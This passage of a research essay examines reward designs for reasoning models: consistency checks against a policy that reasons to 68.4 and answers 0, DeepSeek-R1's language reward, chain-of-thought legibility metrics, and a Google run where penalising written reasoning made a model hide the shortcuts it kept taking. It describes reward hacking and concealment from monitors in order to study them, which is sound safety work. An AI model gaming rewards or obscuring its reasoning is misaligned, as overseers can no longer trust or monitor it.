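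They warn that a model might generate more intermediate results and put off answering. In their experiments with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model trained without a correctness reward found 79.8 percent of results, the highest share of any setting. But its accuracy on the combined test set was 65.0 percent, compared with 84.1 percent when correctness was the only reward.

Searching for text also can't establish that one step follows from another. The reward doesn't penalize length, so a policy could list many plausible equations, including ones it later rejects, and get credit for any that match. With the average reward and the DAPO algorithm, responses to the hardest MATH-500 problems grew from 1,761 to 5,755 tokens, while the share of results found across the combined test set rose by only one point. The extra text may include useful checking, and accuracy on those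 hard problems rose from 41.8 to 46.3 percent.

Some valid solutions lose credit because they use a different approach or skip a step. DeepSeek-V4-pro, which was not used to build the dataset, answered 95.0 percent of the test problems correctly, but its responses contained only 73.6 percent of the shared results.

### Reasoning correctly and answering 0

The majority-vote model that calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0 is a good test for these rewards. Suppose every response in the group does the same and the reasoning contains all the shared intermediate results.

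| Reward | Score for each response |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 |
| Match between the reasoning's conclusion and the answer | 0 |
| Likelihood of the answer under a frozen copy of the original model | near 0 |
| CIR | near 0 |
| SR | 1 |
| Agreement among restarts | maximum |
| Shared intermediate results, maximum version | 1 |

A direct comparison detects the hack because 68.4 and 0 differ. A frozen model given a calculation ending in 68.4 grams should also assign 0 a very low probability. GRPO-CARE would give no bonus in this case because the answer is wrong, but the same likelihood could score responses to questions with no known answer. The reference model would have to change slowly, or it would also learn to assign 0 a high probability.

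CIR is near 0 because the policy would answer 0 no matter where the program cut the reasoning. SR doesn't detect the hack because the verifier reaches 68.4 both times, and the formula never compares 68.4 with the policy's answer. Restarts don't detect it either, because every continuation ends in 0.

Adding a consistency score to a majority vote may not be enough. If most responses answer 0, each of them gets 1 for the vote and 0 for consistency, while a response that answers 68.4 gets 0 for the vote and 1 for consistency. The consistent response gets the higher total reward only if consistency has the larger weight. A safer design would count votes only from responses whose answer matches their reasoning, so that a single response answering 68.4 would win. This filter has to be in place before every response answers 0, because no valid votes would remain after that.

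The policy could then learn to end its reasoning with "so the answer is 0". That ending would pass Sahoo's check of the last number in the reasoning, and it might also score well on likelihood. A reader who follows the whole calculation would still notice the contradiction, and CIR would stay low if the answer was already fixed at 0 before the reasoning began.

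## Rewards on how the reasoning reads: two cases from large laboratories

People who oversee language models have reason to want readable reasoning even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it lets them notice errors such as a calculation that ends in 68.4 when the answer given is 0. DeepSeek-AI rewarded one aspect of readability directly, which slightly reduced performance. But grading reasoning text can also hide a model's behavior. At Google, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts less without taking fewer of them. Neither company tested a perplexity term, but one applied to the chain of thought would train the same text.

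### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. The rewards for correctness and format did not penalize mixing languages, and the base model's training data were mostly in English and Chinese.

For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples. Human annotators and a language model had rewritten R1-Zero's reasoning for this purpose in a conversational, first-person style. Languages still tended to mix during reinforcement learning, so *DeepSeek-R1* introduces a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

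$$R_{\text{lang}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The training program adds this share to the other rewards at full weight. If two responses to a mathematics problem are both in the right format, a correct one with 90 percent of its words in the target language gets 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, and a wrong one entirely in the target language gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so correctness still outweighs language consistency in this example.

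As with other auxiliary rewards, the language reward alone determines the advantages when every answer in a group is wrong or every answer is right. GRPO then turns language shares of 0.90, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00 into advantages of −1.60, 0, +0.53 and +1.07. This pressure stops once all the responses are in one language, because equal shares give advantages of zero. A perplexity term has no such stopping point, since a policy can keep making its text more predictable long after the text is easy to read.

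### What the reward cost

DeepSeek-AI tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that had the same tendency to mix languages. Over about 5,000 steps, the share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward and gradually fell without it. Accuracy on AIME was comparable in the two runs, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek-AI plots these results as curves without giving final scores, so the exact size of the drop is unknown. It considered the drop acceptable because people prefer readable reasoning.

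The experiment doesn't explain the loss. Mixing languages may help the model reason, or the language reward may determine the updates in groups where correctness doesn't vary.

Scores from successive stages of the full model's training put the cost in context.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0% | 57.5% |
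| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 65.9% |

The large drop on AIME occurred during fine-tuning, before the language reward was introduced, and DeepSeek-AI attributes it to the small number of examples. Later training raised the score above its level before the drop. Too much changed between stages to isolate the effect of readability, but the final model's reasoning was easier to read than R1-Zero's, and its answers were more accurate.

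*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in several languages. Without a language-consistency reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, so users who don't read English couldn't follow its reasoning.

### How laboratories now measure readability

A language share is a crude measure, because a response entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a language model grade legibility from 0 to 4, based on whether a typical person who reads the language of the prompt could follow the reasoning without tools. A second score, coverage, measures whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in the wrong language can get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Neither score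 measures whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three report evidence on legibility, but they define and measure it differently. Google described its Gemini 4 Argon model's reasoning as legible, though harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow it.

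Legibility is one of five conditions that Davies and Bearman give for useful monitoring. The model must also need written reasoning for complex tasks, and the text must reflect the computation that produced the answer. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour, and must catch it better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of previous models, and that the model could do many more tasks with no written reasoning. A fluency reward would not help an overseer monitor computation that never appears in the text.

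### Google's misapplied penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

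| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts (frequency of related terms) | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first row could easily mislead, because anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, in line with the second row, from 100 to 126, then unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent drop would therefore reflect less talk about shortcuts rather than a fall in the number mentioned.

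In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to leave them out. An invented example shows how. Passing earns 1, and an honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time. A shortcut always passes, but the grader subtracts 1 if it detects the shortcut. It detects 90 percent of shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 30 percent of those it doesn't.

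| Behaviour | Expected reward if the grader sees the reasoning | If it sees only the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the grader sees the reasoning, leaving out any mention of the shortcut adds 0.6 to the reward. When it sees only the solution, leaving out the mention adds nothing, but the shortcut still earns more reward than an honest attempt. An honest attempt would earn more only if the grader detected over 60 percent of shortcuts from the solution alone.

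Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such penalties don't always backfire. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one language model read another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking in programming tasks. Including the monitor in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimisation pressure was light. Davies and Bearman cite the same work for the risk that a policy learns to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

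### What this implies for perplexity terms

Google penalized the content of the reasoning, lowering the reward when it revealed a shortcut. A perplexity term scores every token by its probability, whatever the subject, so the rise from 11.2 to 36.4 percent is not an estimate of the effect of a perplexity term.

However, a policy can raise either reward by changing its reasoning text without changing how it reaches the answer. A perplexity term could discourage an admission simply because it is unusual. Suppose a 400-token response contains a 20-token sentence explaining that the program returns the expected outputs so that the tests will pass. That sentence averages a log-probability of −2.5 per token, and the rest averages −0.6. Replacing it with a routine sentence of the same length about implementing the function, at −0.5 per token, lowers the response's perplexity from 2.00 to 1.81. Both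 versions pass the tests and get the same correctness reward, but the less informative one gets a higher reward from the perplexity term.

The effect could also be reversed, because in a model that routinely takes shortcuts, the admission might be the most predictable sentence. The direction would depend on the model and the task, and it might change during training.

The choice of scorer matters just as much, because a policy may assign high probability to its own shorthand even when people can't read it, as in these invented averages.

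| Reasoning | Log-probability per token, current policy | Log-probability per token, frozen original model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Private shorthand | −0.3 | −4.0 |

A perplexity reward can't serve as a readability reward if the current policy computes it, because it would favour the shorthand. A frozen model would favour plain English, as the usual drift penalty already does, but it can't distinguish clear writing from boilerplate. VR-CLI used a frozen model to compute its reward, and its planner still wrote seven consecutive sentences that began the same way.

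No published experiment seems to have tested whether a perplexity term makes reasoning easier or harder to oversee. Results on related rewards give some reason for concern. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability reward nearly eliminated the chain of thought on proofs, which would leave an overseer with almost nothing to read. Confidence rewards often led to repetition. But these experiments measured accuracy, length and predictability, not whether the text concealed anything.

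The nearest test measured how training for faithfulness affects readability, rather than the reverse. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write reasoning that its answers depended on more closely, then had another model grade legibility. The reasoning became easier to follow on average, so training for faithfulness can improve readability. This doesn't show that training for readability makes reasoning more faithful, because a model can learn to write a clear justification for an answer it reached some other way.

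To follow up on Google's measurements, a researcher could train a model on programming tasks with known shortcuts, once with a correctness reward alone and once with an added perplexity term on the reasoning. The researcher would have to identify the shortcuts from the programs, since the model may take some without mentioning them in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would then show whether the perplexity term had made the text less informative, and a legibility score would show whether it had made the text easier to read. It would be worth the extra runs to compare perplexity scored by a frozen model with perplexity scored by the current policy.

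### The case for rewarding readability anyway

Unreadable reasoning makes oversight harder. Davies and Bearman point out that if a model reasons about deceiving people in text that nobody can follow, the deception is harder to notice. Reasoning can also become hard to read without any reward on its style, as it did when R1-Zero mixed languages. On this view, some pressure on style is justified, and a small loss of accuracy is acceptable if it gives people text they can check.

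This argument is strong for a reward like DeepSeek-AI's, which targets a specific defect and stops once the defect is gone. It is weaker for a general reward for smooth text. Davies and Bearman note that unreadable reasoning is obvious on inspection, so an overseer at least knows that something is missing. The overseer has no such warning when a fluent account omits the real basis for an answer. DeepSeek-AI also acknowledges that R1's first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says that the style reflects the company's design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

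One alternative is to reward readability only in a separate summary. DeepSeek-AI did this with its helpfulness reward, which scores only the final summary so that it interferes less with the reasoning. Its harmlessness reward also scores the reasoning, so it is more likely to cause the kind of accident Google had.

A reward may affect the reasoning even when it scores only the output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also stopped it from mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though the grader never scored the reasoning. Google saw no such decline when it hid the reasoning from the grader, so the effect isn't inevitable. Developers who apply a perplexity term only to the summary would still need to check what disappears from the reasoning.
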